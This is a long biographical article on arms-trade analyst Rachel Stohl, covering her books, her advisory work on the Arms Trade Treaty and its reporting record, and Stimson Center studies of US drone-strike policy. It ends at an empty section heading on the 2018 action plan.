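# Rachel Stohl: From Arms-Trade Analyst to Head of Research at the Stimson Center

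## Education, early research and two books on the arms trade

Rachel Stohl is an American analyst of the international arms trade. According to her Stimson Center biography, she is the center's Senior Vice President of Research Programs and directs its Conventional Defense Program. The Washington Times, in *Stimson Center*, describes the Washington-based center as a nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank that works on nuclear proliferation, arms trafficking, water management and wildlife poaching, among other things. In 2026 the center's *Staff & Affiliates* page listed Stohl directly after the president, Brian Finlay. Before joining in October 2011, she spent eleven years at the Center for Defense Information, another Washington research group, and two as an associate fellow at Chatham House in London.

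### Conventional arms after the Cold War

Conventional arms are weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones, from rifles to tanks and combat aircraft. They include small arms and light weapons, which one person or a small crew can carry and use, such as pistols, machine guns and portable missiles. An arms transfer is the movement of weapons from one country to another by sale, gift or loan. Diversion happens when legally made or traded weapons go to unauthorised users or uses.

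In June 2016 Stohl told Foreign Policy Interrupted, a project that promotes women experts in foreign policy, that most weapons start out as legal products and are later diverted to the black market. She said the armed group ISIS had won much of its ground with small arms that it stole from stockpiles in the Middle East or that crossed poorly guarded borders, and that the fall of the Gaddafi government in Libya had opened more arsenals. On this view, shrinking the black market has to start with the rules for lawful sales.

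For most of the Cold War, arms control meant nuclear arms control. In *The International Arms Trade*, Stohl and Grillot (2009) attribute the later shift in attention toward conventional weapons to the fall of the Soviet Union, after which wars between states gave way to wars within them. The armies, militias and rebels in those wars relied on conventional weapons, in many cases on small arms alone. Research was slow to catch up, and in *Lethal Commerce*, a volume from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Boutwell, Klare and Reed (1995) still described the spread of small arms as one of the "most important and least studied" security problems of the period.

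Stohl's own interests shifted in the same way. She told FPI that she had wanted to work on preventing a nuclear holocaust. "And then the Cold War ended," she said, and she began to look at what was actually killing hundreds of thousands of people every year, which was conventional weapons. She thought she could help remove the irresponsible and secret part of that threat. She wanted lawful sales to be responsible and open, and did not set out to abolish the trade.

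### Degrees, first posts and the Scoville Fellowship

Stohl earned an honours BA in political science and German at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and an MA in international policy studies at the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California. She also worked at the Program for Arms Control, Disarmament, and Conversion in Monterey and at the United Nations Center for Disarmament Affairs in New York. Her published biographies don't include dates for any of this. The first firm date in her career is fall 1997, when she held a Scoville Fellowship, which places recent graduates with peace and security organisations in Washington. She spent the fellowship at the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a transatlantic research group.

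There she studied surplus weapons in Central America, where several civil wars had recently ended. According to the Scoville Fellowship's *Rachel Stohl*, she tracked the flow of ammunition into the region and co-wrote a paper on destroying leftover arms, *Breaking the Cycle of Violence: Light Weapons Destruction in Central America*. She then wrote a 42-page report, *Deadly Rounds: Ammunition and Armed Conflict*, on ammunition for handguns, rifles and machine guns. Ammunition was a shrewd choice because armed groups have to keep finding cartridges, while a well-kept rifle can serve in several wars. The supply of cartridges therefore gives governments a means of control that they don't have over the stock of old rifles.

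The fellowship also took her back to the UN. She sat in on the meetings of the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, and covered its debates on small arms and on openness about arms holdings for the newsletter *BASIC Reports*.

### The Center for Defense Information

In 1998 Stohl became a senior analyst at the Center for Defense Information (CDI), which retired officers had created as a check on what the Pentagon told the public. Its leading founder, Rear Admiral Gene La Rocque, had interviewed commanders and soldiers in Vietnam in 1967 and reported that the war was unwinnable. POGO's *Admiral La Rocque Leaves Legacy of Challenging the Military-Industrial Complex* names Admiral Eugene Carroll as co-founder and dates the founding to 1971, while Responsible Statecraft's *After 50 years, this DoD watchdog still has plenty of bite* (2022) dates it to April 1972. The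 later date has better support, since a *Wall Street Journal* article and a notice in the *Congressional Record* announced the new group in the spring of 1972.

CDI refused money from the government and from arms makers. It took no positions as an institution, according to Citizendium's *Center for Defense Information*, so that its staff could argue as they saw fit. Its opponents did not consider it neutral. In *The Anti-Defense Lobby Part 1*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Poole (1979) placed it in a network of left-leaning groups, traced at least $530,000 of its income to the Field Foundation, and quoted La Rocque's admission that any group that challenged military power was "going to be of a liberal bent". In 1983 more than 500 retired admirals paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement against La Rocque and the centre.

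Those quarrels, about nuclear weapons and the Pentagon's budget, had ended long before Stohl arrived. The CDI she worked for had grown under Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, who opened offices in Brussels and Moscow after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It had also become a division of the World Security Institute. Stohl left in 2009. CDI dissolved in 2012 and in May of that year became part of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

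In 2004 she wrote "Hired Guns" with William Hartung for *Foreign Policy*, and "The Tangled Web of Illicit Arms Trafficking" for a Center for American Progress volume. She later reworked the second piece for her first book, *The Small Arms Trade*. The endnotes in Perlego's e-book edition cite "Hired Guns" and an older BASIC paper for an estimate that the world had about seven million American M-16 rifles and between one and ten million Israeli Uzis, a range that suggests how imprecise analysts' data were.

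Stohl's most substantial research at CDI measured how the "war on terror" had changed American arms sales. *Questionable Reward*, published in *Arms Control Today* in early 2008, examined 25 countries to which Washington had given a strategic role after September 11. Seventeen were on the Bush administration's own list of "frontline" states, and others were close to Afghanistan or Iraq. Stohl used only US government data, a sensible precaution given CDI's reputation. Her shorter version for the website Foreign Policy In Focus, *The GWOT Effect of Arms for Dictators*, adds some of the totals.

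| US arms and aid to the 25 countries | Five years before September 11 | Five years after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales from government to government | about $1.7 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Sales by US companies | $72 million | more than $3 billion |
| All sales | $1.77 billion | $8.74 billion |
| Military aid (grants and training) | $103 million | $1.98 billion |

Stohl attributed the rise to three policy changes. The United States lifted sanctions on countries including India, Pakistan, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Tajikistan. It offered weapons and training to almost any government that pledged help against terrorism. Congress also let the Defense Department run training and equipment programmes from its own budget, outside the Foreign Assistance Act and the human rights conditions that bind the State Department. One such power, Section 1206, allowed the department to spend $200 million on foreign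 militaries in fiscal year 2006.

She objected on legal and practical grounds. Under American law, arms exports should not support coups, feed existing conflicts or serve human rights abuses. Yet the State Department itself, in its reports for 2006, found "serious", "grave" or "significant" abuses by government forces in more than half of the 25 countries. She also argued that Washington cannot control who uses weapons once it has handed them over. Government auditors had found in July 2007 that nobody could account for nearly 200,000 weapons and other items meant for Iraqi forces, and the Taliban had used arms that the United States gave to Afghan fighters in the 1980s. A government that receives arms because it faces terrorists, she added, has a reason not to defeat them. She wanted Washington to reduce the new Pentagon programmes and to cut back aid to Djibouti, Ethiopia and Pakistan until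 their human rights records improved.

The figures leave little doubt that the surge happened, but its cause is less clear. DefenceTalk, a military news site, reported in a summary of the wider CDI series that American commercial arms sales worldwide had risen elevenfold over the same years, so some of the increase was not specific to these 25 countries. Their commercial purchases grew far faster, more than fortyfold, but from almost nothing, because sanctions had shut several of them out. Pakistan alone signed agreements worth $3.6 billion, about two fifths of the later total.

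Stohl also reported the administration's reply that training makes armies more professional, and that professional armies commit fewer abuses. Her evidence shows that aid and abuse often grew together. It cannot show that the aid made the abuse worse, and she was careful to write that transfers "could fuel" it. But the administration had no better evidence for its claim, and the burden of proof seems to lie with the government that ships the weapons.

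### Chatham House, consulting and teaching

From 2009 to 2011 Stohl was an associate fellow at Chatham House, the Royal Institute of International Affairs. When the Stimson Center announced her appointment in October 2011, it listed two papers she had published in 2010. One was on American policy towards the proposed Arms Trade Treaty, for the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares. The other, written with EJ Hogendoorn for the Center for American Progress, was on how the spread of small arms undermines security and development. She was also advising the United Nations on the treaty at the time.

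Her consulting clients outside the UN are aid agencies and research organizations. The aid agencies are Oxfam and World Vision, which see the effects of weapons where they work. Among the research organizations, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Small Arms Survey in Geneva collect the figures that nearly everyone else in the field relies on, and Project Ploughshares combines research with advocacy. Stohl also reached a wider public than most analysts do. According to Forum on the Arms Trade's *Rachel Stohl*, she appears in "Making a Killing: Inside the International Arms Trade", a documentary on the DVD of the feature film *Lord of War*.

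Stohl also teaches in the Security Studies Program at Georgetown University. HSTalks' *Rachel Stohl*, a speaker's biography from her CDI years, already lists her as an adjunct professor there. She told FPI that she did not expect her students to become arms trade analysts, but wanted them to see how the trade would affect whatever job they took, since almost every post in security or foreign policy involves it in some way.

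### *The Small Arms Trade*

Stohl wrote her first book, *The Small Arms Trade* (2007), with Matt Schroeder and Dan Smith. They wrote it for general readers because most books on the subject were by specialists for other specialists. According to a bookseller's note, Schroeder managed the Arms Sales Monitoring Project at the Federation of American Scientists, and Smith, a retired US Army colonel, worked at the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobby. Another note lists Smith as chief of research at CDI, which would make him a colleague of Stohl's, and Stohl as chair of the Small Arms Working Group, a coalition of American organisations.

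The book opens with a police raid in August 2000, when Italian officers searched Leonid Minin's hotel room and found 1,500 documents. Some allegedly tied him to the sale of nearly 200 tons of weapons and ammunition to Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia. Taylor shared the arms with rebels in Sierra Leone, and both countries were under UN arms embargoes. Minin said that the papers belonged to a business associate. He was freed because Italy's Supreme Court ruled in November 2002 that Italian courts could not try him, as the shipments had never entered Italian territory. The papers included end-user certificates, in which a buyer states who will receive the weapons. A broker could therefore use the paperwork of the legal trade to send arms to a war zone under embargo without breaking any law of the country he worked from.

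Stohl wrote the first four chapters. They cover the AK-47 rifle and its part in Cold War conflicts, the legal and illicit trade in small arms, the human costs, and attempts at control, which range from export rules and embargoes to marking guns and destroying stockpiles. For the AK-47 chapter, she wrote to the Russian manufacturer, Izhmash, in 2005. A director there told her that until the 1980s the Soviet Union had supplied factories and production rights to twelve countries, that those licences had since expired, and that other countries had made the rifle without a licence. The large number of producers helps explain why small arms are so hard to control at the source.

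Schroeder's four chapters cover portable anti-aircraft missiles, from their origins in the 1960s to an al-Qaeda affiliate's attempt to shoot down an Israeli airliner at Mombasa in 2002. Smith wrote the opening history of firearms and the closing look ahead. The three authors argue that the spread and misuse of small arms is among the most pressing security threats of the century because it feeds terrorism, organised crime and state collapse. For the link with terrorism, they cite the State Department's report for 2003, which documented 175 terrorist acts, about half of them involving small arms or light weapons.

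*The Small Arms Trade*, by Stohl and colleagues, reached the shops at the end of 2006 with 2007 on its copyright page. POGO's notice of the book gives November 2006, and a British bookseller lists the paperback under 8 December 2006. The New York Public Library's catalogue gives 2007. The bookseller's ISBN matches the one on the copyright page, so these are all the same edition. Stohl's biographies call the book *The Beginners Guide to the Small Arms Trade* and date it to 2009. KCRW's *Rachel Stohl*, her guest page at the radio station, shows that this title was in use while she was still at CDI. The year 2009 looks like a mistake, perhaps taken from the other book that the biographies list beside it.

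Reviewers liked the book as a primer. The sales page for the e-book, Schroeder, Smith and Stohl's *The Small Arms Trade* (2012), quotes a review in the *Journal of Peace Research* that called it engaging, accessible and "almost exclusively empirical in its approach". Publishers choose which lines to quote, but even this praise is measured, because a scholar who wanted a theory of why weapons spread would need a different book.

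### *The International Arms Trade*

In October 2009, Polity Press published *The International Arms Trade*, which Stohl wrote with Suzette Grillot, then an associate professor of political science at the University of Oklahoma. The book extends beyond small arms to weapons as large as fighter aircraft and warships, and beyond smugglers to governments.

It begins with Libya's release of five Bulgarian nurses and a Palestinian doctor in July 2007, after eight years in prison. The release followed a deal with France and the European Union, both of which denied paying for it. A week later France announced a $405 million arms sale to Libya, the first by a Western country since the EU had lifted its restrictions in 2004. Whatever the connection between the two events, the case shows arms sales serving as a tool of diplomacy, a role most newspaper readers would have missed.

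Stohl and Grillot draw five conclusions. Supply and demand for arms rise and fall with international crises, so the main events in the trade's history are the world wars, the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the war on terror. Conventional arms are harder to regulate than weapons of mass destruction because armies, police forces and civilians have lawful uses for them. The trade is profitable but small compared with other trades. Arms agreements in 2007 came to about $60 billion, compared with $1.7 trillion for oil and gas. Governments often put national security ahead of human security, meaning the safety of ordinary people, and let transfers go unchecked. Finally, controls are weak, and some of the main exporters don't take part in them.

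The two authors slightly overstate the law when they write that Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right to make, import and export arms. The article mentions only self-defence, and governments infer these other rights from it. Few states dispute this old inference, and it limits what any agreement on the arms trade can require of them.

Weak controls and dominant exporters are closely connected. The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom carried out nearly 80 per cent of the trade, and the same five hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council, which imposes arms embargoes. The book devotes its longest chapter to the legal trade and examines each of the five closely. Reviewing *The International Arms Trade* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, the American airman Justin Theriot singled out its finding that Britain, according to a 2006 report, exported weapons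 to every country except North Korea on a list of twenty "countries of major concern". The book also found that Africa's legal purchases of small arms came to just $25 million in 2005. The guns in Africa's wars must largely have come by other routes or from older stocks.

Much of the arms trade was hidden. Stohl and Grillot relied on news reports, UN documents, government data and interviews, and they acknowledged the gaps. *The International Arms Trade*, an Arms Control Association article with the same title as their book, reports that only 32 states had published any national report on arms exports between 1990 and January 2010.

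The reviews were favourable, with reservations. A review of *The International Arms Trade* in the *Central European Journal of International and Security Studies* praised the history and the direct writing, but found some passages unclear and the treatment of human rights and damage to society too thin. The chapter lengths support the criticism of thin treatment. The chapter on consequences has 21 pages, compared with 47 for the one on controls and 51 for the one on legal supply, even though the two authors complain that governments rank human security below national security.

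Theriot recommended the book to the US Air Force but criticized it for a different reason: it seemed to assume that only war-torn countries buy these weapons, and it overlooked states that arm themselves only to deter an attack. This criticism is fair to the chapter on consequences but less fair to the whole book, since the introduction acknowledges that arms sales can strengthen alliances and security. Theriot also doubted that any body could ever govern the trade, because states use weapons to establish their power. By then, Stohl had already advised a UN panel on a more modest idea, a treaty with common rules that each government would apply for itself.

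## Advising on the Arms Trade Treaty and tracking its results

That idea became the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), which the UN General Assembly adopted in April 2013. According to her biography, Stohl was a consultant to the UN expert group that studied the idea in 2008, to a review of the UN's arms register in 2009, and to the treaty process itself from 2010 to 2013. Since then she has spent much of her time checking whether governments comply with the treaty.

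### From the first resolution to the vote

Seven countries, including Argentina, Kenya and the United Kingdom, brought the proposal to the General Assembly in July 2006. The United States cast the only vote against it, according to *Arms Trade Treaty*, a history by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The resolution created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small UN panel of government-appointed members, to study whether such a treaty was feasible.

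Experts from 28 countries met three times between February and August 2008, with Stohl as their consultant. Nearly all the major exporters took part, and many of them doubted that a treaty could work. The group agreed only that all UN members should discuss the matter further, but this kept the doubtful countries in the talks.

In 2009 a working group open to all states took over, and Stohl advised the panel reviewing the UN Register of Conventional Arms. States use the Register, a voluntary system set up in 1991, to report their imports and exports of major weapons. Negotiators later took the treaty's categories of heavy weapons from it.

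At the end of 2009 the General Assembly called a four-week negotiating conference for 2012. This time 153 states voted in favour, 19 abstained and only Zimbabwe voted against. The United States, now under Barack Obama, had switched to voting in favour. But the conference would work by consensus, so any single government could block an agreement.

Stohl was the consultant at the four preparatory meetings, from July 2010 to February 2012, and at both conferences that followed. The first conference ended without a treaty on 27 July 2012, after the United States, followed by Russia and others, asked for more time. The second failed in March 2013 because Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. The treaty's supporters then took that text to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly approved it on 2 April 2013 with 154 votes in favour, the same three states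 against and 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014.

### What the consultant did

A consultant to a UN negotiation helps the chair by collecting delegations' positions, preparing papers and suggesting wording that more delegations might accept, but has no vote and speaks for no government. In the Stimson Center's *Rachel Stohl Selected as One of 50celebrating50 Campaign*, Stohl says she spent five years "advising the two Conference Presidents". These were Roberto García Moritán of Argentina, who presided in July 2012 and had also chaired the 2008 expert group, and Peter Woolcott of Australia, who presided in March 2013. In *Trump’s decision to leave a global arms treaty*, a 2019 op-ed on the Stimson Center's website, she wrote that she had worked with diplomats to draft the treaty's text.

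There is good evidence that Stohl was close to the drafting. Thomas Countryman, the chief American negotiator, co-wrote a 2019 article with her that describes them as having worked together during those years. Her influence on the text is harder to establish, because the successive drafts came out as papers of the chair or the president, and nobody can trace a clause to a particular adviser. Stohl has credited governments with the wording, and wrote that American negotiators fought over each word.

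### How the treaty works

The treaty covers eight categories of conventional arms, from tanks and warships to small arms and light weapons. Each member must run a national system to control its transfers. Governments decide which exports to license, and no UN body can overrule them.

Suppose a company asks its government, a member of the treaty, for permission to sell 2,000 assault rifles to another country's interior ministry. Officials start with Article 6, which lists the transfers a state may never authorise. They must refuse if the sale would break a UN arms embargo, or if they know the buyer would use the rifles for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In this case there is no embargo and they have no such knowledge, so the request goes forward.

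Article 7 then requires the officials to assess the export's risks. They consider whether the rifles would help or harm peace and security, and whether anyone could use them for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, for terrorism or for organised crime. They must also take account of violence against women and children. The officials learn that one of the ministry's riot units shot at demonstrators two years ago. To lower the risk, they can seek, for example, a guarantee that this unit will get none of the rifles. If an "overriding" risk remains, they must refuse the export.

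Under Article 11, exporting governments also have to consider the risk of diversion. The ministry once lost 300 rifles from a depot, so the exporting government might ask for a certificate naming the final user, proof of delivery and better security at the depot, or it might turn the sale down.

If the exporting government approves the sale, Article 13 obliges it to include the rifles in an annual report by 31 May of the following year. It may report either the number authorised or the number exported, and may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. Another government with the same information might have refused the sale. Both decisions would comply with the treaty, which does not define an "overriding" risk and leaves that judgement to the exporter.

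Stohl defends this looseness as deliberate. She told the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs that the drafters had set out to make the treaty "a floor, not a ceiling". Not every country needs export controls as complicated as America's, she said, but each one needs a basic structure, such as a list of controlled weapons and criteria for judging transfers. She told FPI in 2016 that nobody had intended the treaty to be "anti-arms or anti-trade". Without that assurance, the big exporters would probably not have negotiated. But because the treaty sets only a minimum standard, a government can meet it and still make sales that others find indefensible.

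### The baseline survey

More than a year and a half passed between the vote and the treaty's entry into force. During that time, Stohl and Paul Holtom, a British researcher on the arms trade, set up the ATT Baseline Assessment Project (ATT-BAP). They sent every UN member state a questionnaire for comparing its laws and procedures with the treaty, article by article. Governments could use it to find out what they lacked before joining, and to say what help they needed or could offer others. By June 2016, 63 governments had completed it.

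Stohl told FPI that the effects of the arms trade in general are much harder to isolate than those of landmines, where researchers can count casualties or the mines still in the ground. She therefore proposed to take a baseline measure of the control systems and look at them again after five, ten or fifteen years. She said the aim was not to "name and shame" anyone.

That promise probably brought in more replies, but it also makes them weaker evidence. Governments described themselves, and a country may have a law but no trained officials to apply it. The 63 also made up only about a third of the UN's members, and states with working systems had more reason to answer. A later survey, which the Stimson Center helped to run, had the same problem. Varisco, Maletta and Robin (2021), in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, a study for the research institute SIPRI, addressed it to 159 states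 and received 35 replies, most from Europe. They acknowledged that it missed countries that might be struggling with the treaty.

### Ten years of reports

The annual reports are a harder test because states are legally required to submit them by a deadline. Stohl has followed them from the start. She and her Stimson colleague Natalie Bramlett reviewed a decade of reports in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025). They checked which of the 113 states required to report on their 2024 transfers had done so, and read the 50 reports that were public.

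Fifty states, or 44%, had reported on time. By 5 October 2025 the total had reached 72, or 64%. France, one of the world's largest arms exporters, was among the 41 that had still not reported. Twenty-three states had never sent an annual report, and 17 of these were small island states or among the world's poorest countries, which suggests that the failure to report is due more to a shortage of staff than to bad faith. Sixty-seven states had submitted every required report. The Bahamas and Guyana sent their first reports after ten years of being required to do so.

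A report also does little for openness if the public cannot read it. Of the 72 states, 22 let only the secretariat and other members see theirs. The Stimson Center (2025) counted fifteen states that had restricted every report they submitted. Some of this secrecy is odd, because ten of the 22, including China and Brazil, published information on the same year's transfers through the voluntary UN Register. Stohl and Bramlett wondered whether some states want to hide their exports of small arms, and suggested that the treaty's secretariat and the UN look into it.

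The public reports also had gaps. Fifteen states said they had withheld sensitive information, and at least five (Australia, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Poland) left out details of weapons they had sent to Ukraine. Norway and Denmark gave the destination of many small arms only as "multiple states". Iceland gave quantities without naming any buyer. The United Kingdom mixed authorised and actual transfers without marking which were which, so readers cannot add up its figures or compare them with those of other states.

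The Dutch and Swiss governments paid for the study. Both countries are parties to the treaty, but Stohl and Bramlett named the Netherlands among the states that held back data, which is some evidence that they worked independently of their funders.

The newest figures come from *Status of Reporting*, an August 2026 presentation by the treaty's secretariat (Nijs, 2026). It gives reporting rates for every year through the reports on 2025, and some of those years are shown here.

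| Year of transfers | Reports due | Sent by the next annual conference | Sent by August 2026 | Sent on time | Share of reports not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 72% | 87% | 49% | 8% |
| 2018 | 92 | 60% | 78% | 50% | 22% |
| 2020 | 105 | 54% | 75% | 44% | 35% |
| 2022 | 110 | 58% | 73% | 35% | 33% |
| 2024 | 113 | 64% | 69% | 44% | 31% |
| 2025 | 115 | 61% | 61% | 41% | 30% |

The steady fall from 87% to 61% in the fourth column overstates the decline in reporting, because states often report late and have had ten more years to send in their reports for 2015 than for 2025. The third column, which measures each year's reporting after about the same delay, shows that reporting fell in the first few years and has since recovered a little. Secrecy rose until 2020 and then levelled off at about a third.

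In 2026, the Stimson Center published its own analysis of the reports for 2025. Its *Trends in Global Arms Trade Transparency*, for an event on 4 November, described reporting practices as "beginning to stabilize" while conflict and military spending grew. The secretariat's numbers support this, but the level is low for a legal obligation, with four in ten states missing from the summer's count.

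In 2022 Stohl also wrote a report with Ryan Fletcher and Elias Yousif on whether the treaty had helped to counter diversion. The Stimson Center lists a later report by Stohl, Paula Soumaya Domit, Bramlett and others on end-use and end-user controls, the checks on who will receive a weapon and what for. These controls address the weakness exposed by the Minin case, in which a certificate was used to send arms to a country under embargo.

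### Yemen and the question of results

When the treaty passed, Stohl predicted in a statement from the Stimson Center (2013) that warlords and human rights abusers would "have a harder time gaining access to arms". The war in Yemen soon tested that prediction. A Saudi-led coalition began bombing the country in 2015, and Britain and France, both treaty members, kept supplying the Saudis with arms. Varisco and colleagues reported that several non-governmental organisations doubted how effectively members were applying Articles 6 and 7, and how far the treaty was keeping transferred weapons from causing suffering. These groups wanted the annual conferences to discuss difficult sales to particular countries, but governments preferred to discuss regulations and procedure.

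Stohl told FPI in 2016 that air strikes with heavy conventional weapons were adding to the suffering in Yemen, and that the damage could outlast the bombing. She responded to doubts about the treaty mainly by urging patience. She called the spread of its standards "a slow process" and hoped that in five years they would start to shape governments' decisions.

Ten years on, it is hard to say that they have. SIPRI found clear evidence of arms transfers to embargoed destinations in Libya and Yemen in 2025. These are the clearest examples of what Article 6 forbids, though suppliers outside the treaty may account for some of them. The critics are more convincing about Yemen, because the treaty left the decision to the governments that wanted to sell. They cannot show that the treaty has had no effect elsewhere, because annual reports list the sales that governments allowed but not the ones they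 refused. *Arms Trade Treaty Reporting on Small Arms Transfers* (Costa and Holtom, 2026) looked at whether states could also report licence denials, which would be the most direct evidence yet that governments are applying Article 7.

Stohl's studies mostly measure openness and procedure, so they cannot settle whether the treaty saves lives. She is also not a detached judge of it. She wrote the ten-year review, *The Arms Trade Treaty at 10* (2024), with Roberto Dondisch, formerly Mexico's ambassador to the treaty. The review drew on people who had negotiated the treaty or who run it now, who know it best but also have the most reason to want it to last.

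### The American signature

The United States signed the treaty in September 2013, but the Senate never approved it. On 26 April 2019, Donald Trump told the annual meeting of the National Rifle Association (NRA) in Indianapolis that he was revoking the signature. He called the treaty a "badly misguided agreement" (Abramson and Webb, 2019, *U.S. to Quit Arms Trade Treaty*) and said it threatened American sovereignty and the constitutional right to bear arms. The NRA's lobbying arm called it the "most dangerous step yet taken by international gun ban advocates" (NRA-ILA, 2019, *President Trump Withdraws U.S. from United Nations Arms Trade Treaty*).

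The White House also argued that the treaty bound only responsible exporters, because Russia and China had not joined. It said that American law already controlled arms exports strictly, and that from 2020 members could propose amendments Washington might not like.

Stohl responded in several articles within two weeks. She blamed the decision on an "NRA lie", and in a statement for the Arms Control Association (2019) she said the United States was leaving the company of nearly all its closest allies to join governments that flout responsible controls. She and the former chief negotiator argued in *Leaving the Arms Trade Treaty would be another shot in America’s foot* (Countryman and Stohl, 2019) that the move damaged American security and credibility, and they called the administration "innately hostile" to nearly all international cooperation. She also warned that withdrawal could reduce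 American arms exports.

She was right about guns. The treaty does cover small arms, and it encourages governments to keep records of end users, which gave the NRA's fear of a gun registry some basis. But it regulates trade between countries, and its preamble affirms each state's right to control weapons within its own borders. The argument about amendments was also weak, since an amendment binds only the members that accept it.

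The White House had stronger arguments about the exporters outside the treaty and about American law. If the treaty sets a minimum standard that the United States already exceeded, leaving changed little in how Washington licensed its own sales. The United States did lose influence over other governments, though that loss is difficult to measure. Stohl's warning about exports has not held up well, as the United States is still by far the largest arms exporter in the world.

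China, one of the two countries in the White House's example, joined the treaty in 2020, but it keeps its annual reports private. Joe Biden's administration did not reverse Trump's decision. By August 2026 the treaty had 118 members. Ecuador was the newest, and the United States was still not a member. According to the ATT Secretariat, 33 of the world's 50 largest arms exporters belonged to the treaty, but they accounted for less than half of the global arms trade between 2021 and 2025.

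## Armed drones and the question of autonomous weapons

Besides the Arms Trade Treaty, which deals with weapons that governments sell, Stohl's other large subject at the Stimson Center was armed drones, which the United States mostly used itself. An armed drone is an unmanned aircraft that carries weapons and is flown remotely by a human operator. Official reports often call it an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV). Between 2013 and 2018, Stohl directed two studies of American drone policy and wrote a third.

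### Strikes outside war zones

The dispute over American drones was about strikes in countries where the United States was not at war, chiefly Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Few people objected to their use in support of troops in Afghanistan and Iraq. Outside those wars, George W. Bush authorised 49 strikes and Barack Obama more than 550, most of them by drones, according to the Stimson Center's *An Action Plan on U.S. Drone Policy* (2018). By 2014, estimates of the number killed in Pakistan alone ranged from 2,000 to 4,000. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British group, estimated that between 416 and 951 of them were civilians. American officials questioned such figures but published none of their own.

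Officials held that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and its "associated forces" wherever they operated. The laws of war allow a state to kill enemy fighters without legal process. Critics replied that away from the battlefield, human rights law applied, which permits killing only to prevent an imminent threat to life. Outsiders could seldom judge a particular strike, because the government would usually neither confirm nor deny it.

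In May 2013 Obama promised more oversight and a wider debate. The Stimson Center responded by creating a task force, with Stohl as project director.

### The task force of 2014

The task force had ten members. Its co-chairs were John Abizaid, a retired general who had led US Central Command, and Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown law professor who had worked at the Pentagon under Obama. The others included a former general counsel of the CIA, a former deputy director of its Counterterrorism Center, the State Department's former chief lawyer and two former military pilots. They met over the course of a year. Three working groups wrote background papers for them, one on defence and economics, one on ethics and law, and one on export controls.

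The Stimson Center's *Recommendations and Report of the Task Force on US Drone Policy* came out in June 2014. Stohl ran the project but was not one of the task force's ten members, and the report gives their views, not hers.

The members began by rejecting several common charges against drones. Fewer than 1% of the Pentagon's roughly 8,000 drones carried weapons at any one time. A drone can watch a target for days before it fires, so its operators can tell civilians from fighters better than the pilot of a passing jet. The members also denied that remote killing was like a video game, since operators watch their victims for long periods and seem especially prone to post-traumatic stress.

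They worried about the policy that drones had made possible. Suppose officials learn that a suspected bomb-maker is living in a remote Yemeni valley. A commando raid could cost American lives, and both a raid and an attack by manned aircraft could kill bystanders. One suspect might not justify either. A drone strike puts no American at risk, and the Yemeni government can deny that it agreed to it, so officials order a strike they would otherwise have ruled out. As these strikes add up, they anger local people, weaken respect for borders and may draw the United States into a wider war.

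The report cites an estimate that drones had been used in about 98% of 465 targeted killings outside battlefields since November 2002. This estimate fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how many of those killings the government would have attempted without them.

Secrecy made the problem worse. The CIA and the military usually planned strikes together, but the CIA reported its strikes to the intelligence committees in Congress and the military reported its own to the armed services committees. An administration could therefore choose the route where it expected easier questions. In February 2014 Senator Carl Levin tried to question the CIA and the military together at a classified hearing, but the White House refused to give members of his committee the necessary clearances.

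The members also feared that other countries would copy the United States. They imagined Russia using drones to kill peaceful opponents of its annexation of Crimea, calling them terrorists, and saying it could not release the evidence without exposing its sources. The United States would struggle to object because it had said the same things about its own strikes.

The report is weaker on whether the strikes worked. The members observed that extremist groups had spread from the Afghan-Pakistani border to Nigeria, Mali, Libya and Syria during the campaign, but the groups might have spread faster without it. The members seem to have recognised this weakness, since their first recommendation was that the government study the strikes' costs and benefits.

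### Eight recommendations and their grades

In February 2016 Stohl published a report card on how far the Obama administration had followed the task force's advice. It graded the eight recommendations and four more specific demands within them, for a total of twelve goals. An A meant the government had done everything asked, and an F meant it had made no visible progress. The table combines the recommendations with the individual grades from *Grading the Obama Administration's Progress on Drone Policy* (Stohl 2016).

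| Recommendation of June 2014 | Grade in February 2016 |
|---|---|
| 1. Review the costs and benefits of drone strikes against terrorists | Unknown |
| 2. Make the strikes more transparent | D |
| – Acknowledge strikes in foreign countries | C |
| – Publish their number, location and death tolls | F |
| – Publish their legal basis | F |
| 3. Move responsibility for strikes from the CIA to the military | D |
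| 4. Strengthen oversight and accountability | F |
| – Create an independent review commission | Unknown |
| 5. Develop international norms for lethal force outside battlefields | D |
| 6. Assess new drone technology and plan research | Unknown |
| 7. Reform the rules on drone exports and domestic flights | C |
| 8. Speed up the safe entry of civilian drones into US airspace | C |

That made three Cs, three Ds, three Fs and three "unknowns". Stohl used only public information, excluding anything from off-the-record meetings, and acknowledged that the government might have done more in secret. This limitation hardly matters for the transparency grades, because secret steps do nothing for openness. It matters more for the third recommendation, because press reports described a classified June 2015 plan for a joint CIA and military command, and outsiders could not tell how far it had gone. The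 grades measure how closely the government followed the task force's advice, not how good its policy was.

The report card was the center's own work. According to the Stimson Center's *Obama Administration Receives Poor Grades On Reforming U.S. Drone Policy* (2016), task force members contributed to it but did not endorse it as a group. Stohl said Obama risked leaving a legacy "long on rhetoric but short on substance". She proposed six steps he could still take, including releasing his secret guidance on strikes, the legal memos behind them and figures for past strikes.

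### The action plan of 2018

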